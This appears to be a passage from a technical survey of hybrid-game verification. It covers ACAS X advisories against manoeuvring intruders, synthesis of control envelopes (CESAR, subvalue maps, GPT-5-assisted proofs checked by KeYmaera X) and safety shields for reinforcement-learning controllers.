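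Bohrer's doctoral thesis adds a synthesis tool for Kaisar that turns a checked strategy into running code. Its approach resembles that of VeriPhy, a 2018 tool for hybrid systems that wraps an untrusted controller and replaces any potentially unsafe action with one proved safe. According to the Worcester Polytechnic Institute project page *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, follow-up work extended such end-to-end tools to constructive hybrid games and so to a wider range of models. EVE's program allows exactly one move in each situation, which leaves a wrapped controller no freedom. Since 2024, other researchers have used dGL to compute control envelopes that permit many moves.

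## Aircraft collision avoidance against an intruder that may manoeuvre, 2022

ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot how fast to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved under what conditions this advice is safe, but assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced that assumption with a hybrid game in which the intruder's pilot also makes decisions.

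The same agency began to develop the older system, TCAS, in the 1970s. TCAS has prevented several collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. The table divides a five-dimensional state space into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. Both teams therefore proved a condition under which an advisory is safe, so that anyone can check the table's advice against it.

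### The encounter as a game

The protected aircraft is the ownship. A near mid-air collision occurs when the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Four variables describe the encounter:

- r, the horizontal distance
- s, the speed at which that distance shrinks
- h, the intruder's height above the ownship
- v, the ownship's climb rate minus the intruder's

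An advisory consists of a direction w (1 for up, −1 for down) and a target V for the relative climb rate. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", for example, has w = 1 and, if the intruder is flying level, V = 1,500 ft/min. With L as the safety condition, the game with a vertically manoeuvring intruder is essentially:

L → [((?true ∪ ((w := 1 ∪ w := −1); V := ∗; ?L)); (a := ∗; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ A))ᵈ; (b := ∗; ?(−c < b < c); {r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a − b})∗)∗] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100)

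The goal stands behind a box, so the ownship's pilot is Demon, and Angel plays everything else:

| Order | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the current advisory or issue any other that satisfies L | Angel |
| 2 | The ownship's vertical acceleration a, up to A either way | Demon |
| 3 | The intruder's vertical acceleration b, less than c either way | Angel |
| 4 | How long the aircraft fly, with no upper limit | Angel |
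| 5 | Whether to repeat steps 3 and 4, start a new round or stop | Angel |

Angel chooses the advisory so that the proof covers every advisory that satisfies L. If the pilot chose it, the theorem would cover only the best one.

The inner loop lets the intruder change its acceleration many times before the pilot acts again, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The pilot needs an acceleration that works whatever the intruder does next.

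### The condition for a single advisory

In the simplest class of games, an advisory counts as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever without needing another. The condition L compares the intruder's position with a nominal path, which the ownship would fly if it did the minimum the advisory requires. For a climb, the ownship accelerates upwards at m until its relative climb rate reaches V, then holds that climb rate. ACAS X assumes m is a quarter of g for most advisories and a third of g for the urgent ones that strengthen an earlier advisory.

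If v is below V at the start, the nominal path's height after t seconds is

p(t) = vt + mt²/2 until t = (V − v)/m, and p(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/(2m) afterwards.

The condition L for a climb is then:

for every t ≥ 0, |r − st| > 500 or p(t) − h > 100.

That is, whenever the intruder is close horizontally, the nominal path must be more than 100 feet above it. Descents are the mirror image.

If the intruder flies straight, the pilot wins by accelerating at m until v reaches V and then choosing zero. Against an intruder that can accelerate vertically at up to c, the pilot accelerates at m + c until v reaches V, and at c from then on. The proof uses L as the invariant:

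1. While v is below V, the relative acceleration a − b is more than m, because b is less than c. Once v has reached V, a − b is still positive, so v stays at V or above.
2. The ownship is therefore never below the nominal path, and whenever the round ends, the nominal path from its new position is at least as high as the rest of the old one.
3. L is then still true. At t = 0 it rules out a near collision at that moment.

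The variables h and v are relative to the intruder, so the same formula L works whether or not the intruder manoeuvres vertically. But the ownship must be able to accelerate at m + c, where c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. If the ownship can accelerate at g/2 and m is g/4, the theorem covers intruders that accelerate at up to g/4. For a strengthened advisory, the limit falls to g/6.

### A head-on encounter

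Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach head-on at a closing speed of 800 ft/s, or about 470 knots. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. Let m be 8 ft/s², about a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

On the nominal path, the ownship reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds, when it has climbed 39 feet. It passes 100 feet after 5.56 seconds. In that time the intruder covers 4,450 feet, so the advisory satisfies L if the distance is more than 4,950 feet. At 5,000 feet, the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 5.6 seconds, when the ownship has climbed 102 feet on the nominal path.

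If the intruder accelerates upward at 4 ft/s² from the start, it rises 63 feet in those 5.6 seconds. If the ownship flies the nominal path, the vertical separation is only 38 feet, which is a near collision. Under the winning strategy, the ownship accelerates at 12 ft/s² instead, and the separation is again at least 102 feet. By then the ownship is climbing at about 2,850 ft/min, nearly twice the advised rate.

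A pilot who does only what the display requests may therefore collide even though the advisory satisfies L. In the earlier model, which has no opponent, the theorem covers every response that complies with the advisory. The game allows the intruder a wider range of behaviour, but its theorem guarantees only that the pilot has some response that avoids a collision.

The game also puts no limit on climb rates. An intruder that accelerated at 4 ft/s² for 21 seconds would be climbing at 5,000 ft/min, the top of the range that Jeannin and colleagues give for typical encounters. The winning strategy would then have the ownship climbing at 6,500 ft/min, which may be faster than the aircraft can climb.

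All seven games of Cleaveland and colleagues also leave out pilot delay. ACAS X assumes that a pilot needs up to five seconds to react to a first advisory and three to react to a strengthened one. Jeannin and colleagues include this delay and let the ownship accelerate in the wrong direction while it lasts. If the pilot in the example flew level for five seconds before climbing, the minimum distance would grow from 4,950 to 8,950 feet, even against an intruder that never manoeuvres.

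### An intruder that changes its closing speed

In another game the intruder keeps its vertical speed but can change the closing speed s, for example by turning, to any value from zero up to a maximum. The safety condition must hold for every constant s in that range. This also covers a varying s, because whatever distance the intruder has closed by time t, some constant speed in the range would have closed the same distance. The pilot's strategy is the same as against an intruder that flies straight.

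Slowing down can be more dangerous than holding speed. Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,000 ft/min and has an advisory not to descend any faster. The intruder is flying level 300 feet below it and 5,000 feet away. At a closing speed of 800 ft/s, the intruder is out of the way after 6.9 seconds, while the ownship is still 185 feet above it. At 400 ft/s, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from 11.25 to 13.75 seconds, and the vertical separation falls to 100 feet after 12 seconds. The advisory therefore satisfies the condition for a fixed closing speed of 800 ft/s but not the one for a variable closing speed.

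The intruder cannot turn round and chase the ownship, because s cannot be negative. The ownship cannot turn. No game allows the intruder to manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally in the same encounter.

### Advisories that a later one can correct

An advisory that must be safe forever has to be strong and early, and pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the ACAS X designers, the designers considered many of the unsafe cases false alarms, since the system would have issued a stronger advisory later. The two teams therefore also studied "safeable" advisories, which are either safe or can still be made safe by a later one.

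In the head-on encounter, suppose the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart and the advisory is "do not descend". A pilot who obeys by flying level will meet the intruder, so L is false. But after five seconds the aircraft are 16,000 feet apart and a climb at 1,500 ft/min is still safe, so the advisory is safeable.

Cleaveland and colleagues reached this result through two bounded-time games, in which an advisory must prevent a near collision only for ε seconds. A later advisory may reverse the direction, so the proof must also bound how high the ownship could be by then. The condition adds an upper path, on which the ownship climbs as fast as is assumed in the model, and requires the intruder to stay clear below the lower path or clear above the upper one. If no advisory meets the condition after ε seconds, Angel has no legal move and the ownship wins automatically, so a bounded-time theorem guarantees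 nothing beyond ε.

The safeable condition closes this gap. It requires safety for ε seconds and then a follow-up advisory that satisfies L. The follow-up keeps the same direction for the lower path and reverses direction for the upper path. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this condition is an invariant, so a suitable next advisory always exists. The formula allows the follow-up any target climb rate, including rates that ACAS X never advises.

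Against a vertically manoeuvring intruder, the strategy for a climb has three cases:

| Relative climb rate | Ownship's acceleration |
|---|---|
| Below the target V | m + c |
| Between V and the upper limit | 0 |
| Above the upper limit | −c |

The middle case works only if the pilot learns immediately that the relative climb rate is about to leave the band, because the intruder can push it out at any moment. The proof also requires the upper path's acceleration to exceed m + 2c. If that acceleration is half of gravity and m is a quarter, which are typical values, the intruder's acceleration c must stay below an eighth of gravity, half of what the single-advisory game allows.

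The two games that combine a time limit with a vertically manoeuvring intruder have a loophole. Before choosing an acceleration, the ownship sets a bound on the intruder's acceleration, and the intruder may move only if it respects that bound. Cleaveland and colleagues intend this to cover pilots who cooperate or announce their limits. But the published formulas allow a bound of zero, which makes every acceleration illegal. The intruder can then never move, and the ownship wins from any state that is not already a near collision. The strategy in the proof doesn't use this loophole, because it sets the bound to c. Requiring a bound of at least c would rule out this trivial win and still allow that strategy.

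### Proof effort

Cleaveland and colleagues proved all seven theorems in KeYmaera X, with Mathematica deciding the real arithmetic.

| Advisory must be safe | Intruder | Steps in the proof script | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | Flies straight | 163 | 18 s |
| Forever | Changes its vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| Forever | Changes its closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
| For ε seconds | Flies straight | 540 | 112 s |
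| For ε seconds | Changes its vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
| Until a follow-up | Flies straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Until a follow-up | Changes its vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

The last proof is shorter than the one before it because experience with the easier game led to a better design. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that the figures depend on design choices and are only a rough guide to effort.

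Finding the strategies and invariants took the most thought, but the researchers also had to help with the arithmetic by splitting cases by hand, supplying the values that the strategy prescribes, and removing assumptions that a step did not need. Even so, Mathematica spent 1,163 seconds on arithmetic in the last proof, only 247 of them on attempts that succeeded.

### From a safe manoeuvre to the deployed system

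The theorems show that a safe manoeuvre exists if the advisory satisfies the condition, but not that ACAS X issues only such advisories. Jeannin and colleagues checked this for the version of ACAS X they examined and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. To compare the ACAS X advisory table with their condition efficiently, they derived an equivalent formula without "for every t" and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. The same formula would work for the game with a vertically manoeuvring intruder, because L is the same.

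The same gap remains if a neural network replaces the table. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained one to save storage and computing time, and other researchers have tried to verify such networks. Cleaveland and colleagues consider those methods limited because the solvers handle linear regions but not continuous motion, and the safe regions have curved borders. Even a network that closely approximates the table may issue an advisory that violates L unless a runtime check blocks it.

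Later work has made the geometry easier to handle. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives the quantifier-free formula automatically from the nominal path. According to that paper, the earlier KeYmaera X proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses a refinement proof to replace the original condition with the quantifier-free one in a system already proved safe. Its ACAS X example is the model in which the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues had planned to add horizontal manoeuvres by the ownship, and to let the intruder turn in the game with follow-up advisories.

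## Computing all safe control actions from a game, 2024 to 2026

The condition L for aircraft advisories and the conditions J and E for the following car each allow many different controllers, but people had to find these conditions by hand. Since 2024, Aditi Kabra, Jonathan Laurent, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer have developed methods that compute such conditions from the game.

### Why one strategy is not enough

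A strategy such as EVE's program prescribes a single move, which may be safe but useless. In Kabra and colleagues' 2025 model of a surgical robot, the robot multiplies the effect of the surgeon's force by a factor g ≥ 0 to keep the instrument from crossing a boundary plane. Choosing g = 0 always wins this game, because the instrument then never moves. To be useful, the controller needs the full set of safe values of g, so that it can restrict the surgeon's force only as much as necessary.

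A control envelope describes many safe actions in each state, and a controller may choose any of them. Suppose a train at position p with speed v must stay short of a point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it decides again at least every T seconds. At 40 m/s, with B = 1 m/s², it needs 800 m to stop. If A is 0.5 m/s² and T is 2 seconds, it may accelerate only if e is more than 921.5 m away. Beyond that distance, the choice can depend on the timetable or the price of electricity, and the safety proof stays the same. A monitor can also use the envelope to supervise a controller that is too complex to verify, because it only has to check each chosen action against the envelope.

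### CESAR and the controller with blanks

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, start from a controller in which the engineer has left the conditions blank. (They presented the algorithm at a conference in 2024.) For the train, the engineer writes:

A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ □ → [(((?□₁; a := A) ∪ (?□₂; a := −B)); t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0})∗] e − p > 0

The first blank stands for the states in which the train can still stay safe, and the other two stand for the conditions under which it may accelerate or brake. This is a dL formula, so the box means that every run is safe.

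A solution must make every run safe and always leave at least one action available. Writing "false" in the first blank trivially meets both requirements, because the formula then covers no states. CESAR therefore looks for the solution that covers the most states and, among solutions covering the same states, permits the most actions.

The question is about a hybrid system, but a game describes the best answer. The controller's choices have to work in its favour, which dL's box does not allow. With Angel as the controller (CESAR reverses the roles), the best formula for the first blank is

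I = ⟨((a := A ∪ a := −B); t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}ᵈ)×⟩ e − p > 0.

The best condition for allowing an action is that one round with this action is certain to end in a state where I holds. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is better. But a train's controller can't solve a game before every decision, so CESAR looks for a formula of ordinary arithmetic that implies I.

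Its first attempt restricts Angel to a single action that she repeats forever. Setting a to −B a second time changes nothing, so the loop and the deadline T can go:

⟨a := −B; {p′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0}ᵈ⟩ e − p > 0

As with the following car, the stopping distance is v²/(2B), so the first blank becomes e − p > v²/(2B). For the acceleration blank, CESAR computes when one round of accelerating preserves this condition. The result has the same form as the following car's condition E:

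e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

Braking is always permitted. These are the formulas behind the 800 m and 921.5 m above.

### When the fallback has to change

Repeating a single action is not always enough to stay safe. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move only left or down, at constant speed V. The corridor ends in a wall on the left, and before the wall a passage of the same width, 2R, leads down. A robot in the passage can go down forever, but one to the right of the passage must go left first and then turn down.

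To cover this case, CESAR lets Angel plan a switch after a time θ, though the environment may delay her next decision until θ + T. The plan works when the distance the robot travels in time T is less than the width of the passage (VT < 2R). For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s past a 2 m wide passage gets at least one chance to turn while level with it if T is 0.5 seconds. If T is 3 seconds, the robot may pass the opening before its next decision, and it can't come back.

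CESAR can add further switches in the same way. It stops when another switch adds no new states or when it reaches a limit set by the user. Planning a finite number of switches doesn't help with systems that need unlimited switching, such as a vehicle that must keep moving round a closed track.

To prove that a solution is the best possible, it is enough to show that the opponent wins from every state the solution leaves out. In the train example, the proof can compare two copies of the train, one that brakes and one that may act in any way. If the braking copy is always at least as safe, an opponent that beats the braking train also beats a train with any other controller.

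Kabra and colleagues tried CESAR on eight benchmarks. It found a solution to each in 14 to 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X then confirmed all eight. The researchers tested optimality by hand and found six of the solutions optimal. Three of those six needed switching. One was for a power station that may never dispense more energy than it has produced, so it must produce energy, dispense its quota and then return to producing.

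The two solutions without an optimality result involve differential equations that CESAR can't solve exactly. It uses invariants of the motion instead, which may exclude some safe states. The other bottleneck is quantifier elimination, which removes "for all" and "there exists" from arithmetic formulas. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially. Simplifying the formulas between steps cut the time for one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

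CESAR's template covers only problems in which the controller picks from a finite list of actions, the environment controls only the timing, and the goal is safety. It doesn't cover a lead car that can brake at any time.

### A formula for every part of the game

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, from 2025, removes these restrictions. Kabra and colleagues attach a formula to every subgame, from a single assignment to the whole game. Each formula describes states from which Angel is known to win the rest of the game. They call this collection of formulas a subvalue map, because the formulas may omit some winning states but never include a losing one.

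The map also works as an envelope. Whenever Angel has a choice, she may make any move after which the formula for the next subgame is true.

Correct formulas alone don't guarantee that Angel always has a permitted move. If a map puts "false" on a winning branch, that formula is still correct, but it may leave Angel with no permitted move in a state marked as winning in the map. An inductive subvalue map rules this out through a condition on each kind of subgame. In the table, S(α) is the formula for α.

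| Subgame | Condition |
|---|---|
| Assignment, test or motion α | From S(α), Angel can make α end where the next formula is true |
| γ ∪ δ | S(γ ∪ δ) implies S(γ) or S(δ) |
| γ ∩ δ | S(γ ∩ δ) implies both S(γ) and S(δ) |
| γ; δ | S(γ; δ) implies S(γ), and γ must end in S(δ) |
| γ× | S(γ×) implies both S(γ) and the goal of the loop, and γ must end in S(γ×) |
| γ∗ | From S(γ∗), Angel can reach the goal using only permitted moves, and γ must end in S(γ∗) |

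The same conditions apply to the parts γ and δ in turn. For a Demonic loop they amount to the loop invariant rule.

The map must permit a way out of any loop that Angel controls. Suppose she wants x ≥ 0 in the game (x := x + 1 ∪ x := x − 1)∗, starting from x = −1. She can win by adding 1. But if the map forbids the addition, she can only keep subtracting and never reaches a state where she may stop, even though the game itself allows her to win.

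Each round of a Demonic loop must also end in S(γ×), not just in the goal. If a round ended with the car one metre from a wall at full speed, it would satisfy "no collision yet", but the controller would lose in the next round.

Kabra and colleagues prove that every game has a maximal map, which permits at least as much as any other inductive map. The maximal map gives each subgame the dGL formula stating that Angel can win the rest of the game. The comparison between maps counts only states that play can reach. Otherwise, a map that never lets Angel start could count as permissive because of the formulas it gives to later subgames, which play never reaches.

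No algorithm can evaluate the formulas of the maximal map in every case. The synthesis algorithm therefore uses only polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A computer can check these quickly in any given state, but they may describe a smaller set than the maximal map does.

### The algorithm on a small game

The algorithm works backward from the goal. It calculates the formulas for most subgames directly, but for each loop it guesses an invariant, processes the loop's body and then checks the guess. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with the game

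⟨(((v := v + a)∗ ∪ (v := v − 1; a := ∗)); {x′ = v}ᵈ)×⟩ x > 0.

In each round, Angel either adds a to the speed v any number of times or lowers v by 1 and picks a new a. Demon then chooses how long x moves at speed v. He also decides when the game ends.

To guess an invariant for the outer loop, the algorithm solves a simpler game. It replaces all the rounds with one, since Demon can already make a single round last as long as he likes. It also replaces the inner loop with the assignment v := v + an, where Angel chooses n ≥ 0. Angel wins this simpler game if x is positive and she can make v at least 0. Some n achieves that exactly when v ≥ 0 or a > 0. The other branch works when v ≥ 1, which the condition v ≥ 0 already covers. The guess is therefore x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0).

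With this guess as the condition for the end of each round, the algorithm computes:

| Subgame | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {x′ = v}ᵈ | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 | With a negative speed, Demon could wait until x reaches 0 |
| a := ∗ | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 | Any value of a will do |
| v := v − 1 | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1 | The speed must still be at least 0 afterwards |
| (v := v + a)∗ | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) | A second guess, from the game with n |
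| v := v + a | x > 0 ∧ (v + a ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) | The second guess must hold after the addition |
| The choice ∪ | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) | One of the two branches must be winnable |

The second guess is correct because Angel can stop immediately if v ≥ 0, and otherwise a is positive and enough additions make v ≥ 0. The first guess is correct because it implies both the goal x > 0 and the formula for the choice, which is identical to it. Angel therefore wins whenever x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0.

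Suppose x = 5. If v = 2 and a = −1, Angel may apply the addition up to twice, which lowers v no further than 0, or take the other branch and pick any new a. If v = −3 and a = 1, she must apply the addition at least three times. If v = −3 and a = −1, she has lost, because neither branch can raise v before Demon moves. Demon wins from every state that the formula excludes, so the formula is exact.

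### Results without a language model

The algorithm solved five new problems that neither CESAR nor NYCS, an older tool for games on hybrid automata, could handle:

| Problem | Difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that must reach a target | Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states | 21 s |
| Train that decides when to act | Finding the event that requires braking | 23 s |
| Highway driving | A lead car that may brake at any time | 91 s |
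| Surgical robot | Infinitely many possible actions | 168 s |
| Vehicle on a closed track | Unlimited switching | 233 s |

The highway result is correct for its model but too cautious for real cars. The follower may continue only if it is behind the lead car and no faster. A follower at 22 m/s behind a lead car at 20 m/s is outside the envelope, even with a gap of one kilometre. If both cars brake at 8 m/s² and then stay stopped, a gap of just over 5.25 m is enough. But the model allows negative speeds, so the lead car can brake into reverse and keep accelerating backwards, and a follower that brakes no harder never loses its extra speed. A synthesis tool can't correct this mistake, because it computes the best envelope it can for the game it is given.

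On CESAR's eight benchmarks, the new algorithm found the same envelopes in 12 to 311 seconds, about as fast as CESAR on the same computer. These times are only a rough guide, since CESAR took 312 seconds on the coolant problem in this comparison but 49 in its original evaluation.

The algorithm did worse on 25 randomly generated problems in which every parameter had a fixed value. A quadcopter flies forward at constant speed, must go up or down for at least one second at a time, and has to pass up to five obstacles to reach a safe zone. The algorithm solved 17 problems and hit the 20-minute time limit on the other 8. Two of the failures had only two obstacles, and two of the successes had none. NYCS solved all 25. It represents sets of states as polytopes, which suits this kind of problem, but it needs a number for every parameter, whereas the newer algorithm can leave a parameter such as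 a train's braking rate as a symbol.

### Language models as proposers

The 2025 algorithm relies on a library of rules for rewriting loops into simpler games, and a new kind of problem may need a new rule. In March 2026, Kabra and colleagues replaced much of this guesswork with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, first for proofs and then for envelopes.

To find a proof, the model first analyses the game and notes which player controls what. It then writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, the model summarises what it learned from the error and tries again. For the predator–prey game, it had to supply the loop invariant, the number of animals to add (g/d − x for the prey, where g/d is the equilibrium level), and a rarely used rule showing that populations at equilibrium stay there. The 49-line script includes a proof that 1 = 1, which works around a bug in KeYmaera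 X.

To compute an envelope, the program works backward through the game as before. It calculates simple steps itself and uses the model to generate formulas at loops, differential equations and choices. Z3 or KeYmaera X then checks each formula. If a check fails, the model decides whether to look for a harder proof or go back and change an earlier guess.

The five test problems were the predator–prey game, a train with air brakes, a reactor with a temperature limit, a coolant system with a deadline, and a pair of coupled oscillators.

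| Task | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | KeYmaera X's own automation | 0 of 5 |
| Proof | Model sees all earlier attempts, without summaries | 2 of 5 |
| Proof | Full method | 5 of 5 |
| Envelope | The 2025 algorithm | 0 of 5 |
| Envelope | Model, without harder proofs or its own choice of where to go back | 2 of 5 |
| Envelope | Full method | 4 of 5 |

For each proof, Kabra and colleagues allowed two sets of four parallel attempts and spent at most 12 dollars per set. Nine of the ten sets succeeded. The first set of attempts on the coolant problem took 47 minutes, while a human expert had needed three days to prove it, by the researchers' informal account. For envelopes, they allowed four attempts and 10 dollars per problem. The coolant problem used all 10 dollars, which suggests that it was the one failure, and the others cost between 0.70 and 5.50 dollars.

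The comparison covers only five problems, all chosen by the developers, and the 2025 algorithm might have solved some of them with extra rules. The comparison still supports the claim that the model reduces the need to write such rules, since the same method worked on very different equations.

The model's errors waste time and money, but they can't make a sound checker accept a false formula. The oscillator problem shows why checking is easier than guessing. The sum of the two oscillators' positions must never exceed a positive limit. If the oscillators start with opposite positions and opposite velocities, the equations keep them opposite, so the sum stays at 0. Someone has to think of this, but confirming it takes only a short calculation.

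### What people still have to do

| Step | CESAR | 2025 algorithm | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the game and the goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Choose the kind of solution | Program seeks the largest | Program seeks a large one | Person, in ordinary language |
| Find invariants | Program, within its template | Program, with rules that people may need to add | Model |
| Check that the solution is safe | Program | Program | Program |
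| Check that it is the best | Person, in the experiments | Comparison with a map for Demon | Not attempted |

The wording of the plain-language request affects the result. The request for the oscillators was to keep them opposite each other, which reveals the main idea of the solution. The request for the predator–prey game was to reach equilibrium as soon as possible. The resulting map allows only one choice of how many prey and predators to add, so it is no more permissive than a single strategy.

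The prover also doesn't check whether a solution is the one the person asked for. Without the initial planning step, the model produced three verified maps, one of which solved the problem differently than requested. A map that covers no starting states would also pass every safety check, so someone has to inspect which states a map covers before relying on it. If the map passes this inspection, a learned controller can explore freely within it, as long as the real system behaves like the game.

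## Shields for learning controllers among uncooperative actors, 2018 to 2026

A control envelope can permit several actions, and reinforcement learning is one way to choose among them. A learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to earn more reward. Early in training it acts almost at random, which is harmless in a simulator but could kill someone on a road. Training also doesn't prove that the finished policy is safe. A shield addresses both problems by checking every action before the machine carries it out.

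### From a winning region to a shield

Let W be a set of states in which the controller always has a move that keeps the system safe and in W. The states that satisfy J in the car-following game are an example. At each decision, the shield does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the action that the policy proposes.
2. It checks that the system stays safe and ends the round in W, whichever reply the opponent picks from those the game allows.
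3. If the check succeeds, the machine carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action that passes the check.

By the definition of W, a substitute exists in every state of W. The shield doesn't have to try each of the opponent's replies. For the car, the condition E from the proof already accounts for every reply, so the shield checks a single inequality.

In the worked example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the follower makes a decision every half second, and the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the gap is 18 m and the follower's learned policy proposes to accelerate, the shield blocks it, because accelerating is safe only when the gap is more than 22.0 m. The follower brakes instead, which is safe above 8.3 m.

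If the follower sped up and the lead car braked as hard as it could, the lead car would stop 43 m ahead of the follower's current position. The follower would need 47 m to stop, so it would hit the stationary car at about 7 m/s.

The intervention can be short. If the lead car keeps driving at 20 m/s, the follower has slowed to 17 m/s after half a second and the gap has grown to 18.75 m. Speeding up now requires a gap of only 10.75 m, so the shield allows the acceleration it had just blocked.

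### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee is a short theorem. Suppose that a proof or a computation has established three facts about the model:

- Every state in W is safe.
- In every state of W, the shield permits at least one action.
- After a permitted action, every reply that the game allows keeps the system safe until the next decision and leaves it in W.

Then every run is safe, whatever the policy proposes, if four further conditions hold in reality:

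- The system starts in W.
- The other actors and the physics stay within the rules of the game.
- The shield reads the true state.
- The shield checks every action, and the machine carries out what the shield decides.

The proof is by induction over decisions. The system starts in W, and each round returns it to W. The conditions do not depend on how the policy works or how long it has trained, so the guarantee covers an untrained neural network as well as a trained one.

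In dGL, the same idea amounts to giving the follower's choices to Demon:

J → ⟨(((?E; a := A) ∪ (?v > 0; a := −b) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0))ᵈ; (c := ∗; ?c ≥ −B)ᵈ; t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = c, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ w ≥ 0}ᵈ)×⟩ y > x

Demon now plays both the lead car and the learner, and loses if the learner picks an action that the shield forbids. The formula treats the learner as an opponent, so it doesn't matter whether the learner is clumsy or malicious. A separate proof must show that the shield always permits some action, because a shield that permitted nothing would leave Demon without a legal move and make the formula vacuously true.

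### Shields from finite games

In 2015 Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) extended the idea to learning agents. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the environment with a finite automaton that allows at least everything the real environment can do. They combine this automaton with a safety specification in temporal logic and solve the resulting game by working backward, as in discrete controller synthesis.

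One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. The valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner must save energy without prior knowledge of how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

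A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learner faces an ordinary learning problem with the unsafe actions removed. A post-posed shield corrects the learner's choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a trained policy that cannot take a list as input.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the automaton and everything observed so far could make that action lead to a violation.

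### Shields from dL proofs

Finite games need a finite description of the environment. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built shields for hybrid systems from proofs in dL. They start from a verified controller that leaves several actions open. ModelPlex, a tool in KeYmaera X, derives two checks from the model:

- The controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could have taken the proposed action.
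- The model monitor checks whether the last observed change of state fits the differential equations.

In the car-following game, the lead car can slow by at most 4 m/s in half a second. If it slows by 5 m/s in that time, a model monitor reports a mismatch.

As long as the model monitor succeeds, the agent chooses among verified actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it stays safe during and after learning. They tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control and call the results preliminary. Within the modelled states, the shielded agent found safe policies faster than the original learning algorithm.

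Their proofs use dL's box, which requires a property to hold for every behaviour of the environment that the model allows and for every choice it leaves open to the controller. The box can therefore be used to verify a finished shield, but not to express whether one exists. For the copying game, the dL formula [(d := 1 ∪ d := −1); (a := 1 ∪ a := −1)] a = d is false, although a controller that sees d can always match it. The formula becomes true only with added tests that force a to equal d.

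### A shield that relaxes as it gathers information

A fixed shield must account for the worst opponent and the worst physics that the designer considers possible. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) develops shields that permit more actions as measurements arrive. The safety proof, again in dL, contains symbols for bounds on unknown quantities, and an inference module tightens these bounds from noisy data while the system runs.

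One example is a train that brakes at 4 m/s² on a track with unknown slopes, which may push it forward at up to 2.5 m/s². With only this information, the shield must use a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 300 m from 30 m/s. If each slope measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the shield may be wrong with probability 10⁻⁷, a single measurement needs a margin of 5.2 m/s², which is larger than the known bound of 2.5 m/s². The average of 100 measurements needs a margin of 0.52 m/s². If that average is zero and the slope barely changes, the stopping distance shrinks to about 130 m.

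Each inference uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer tolerates. The agent can learn when to use this budget, but it must choose which measurements to use without seeing their values, since it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. If the environment fits the model and the starting state satisfies the invariant, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

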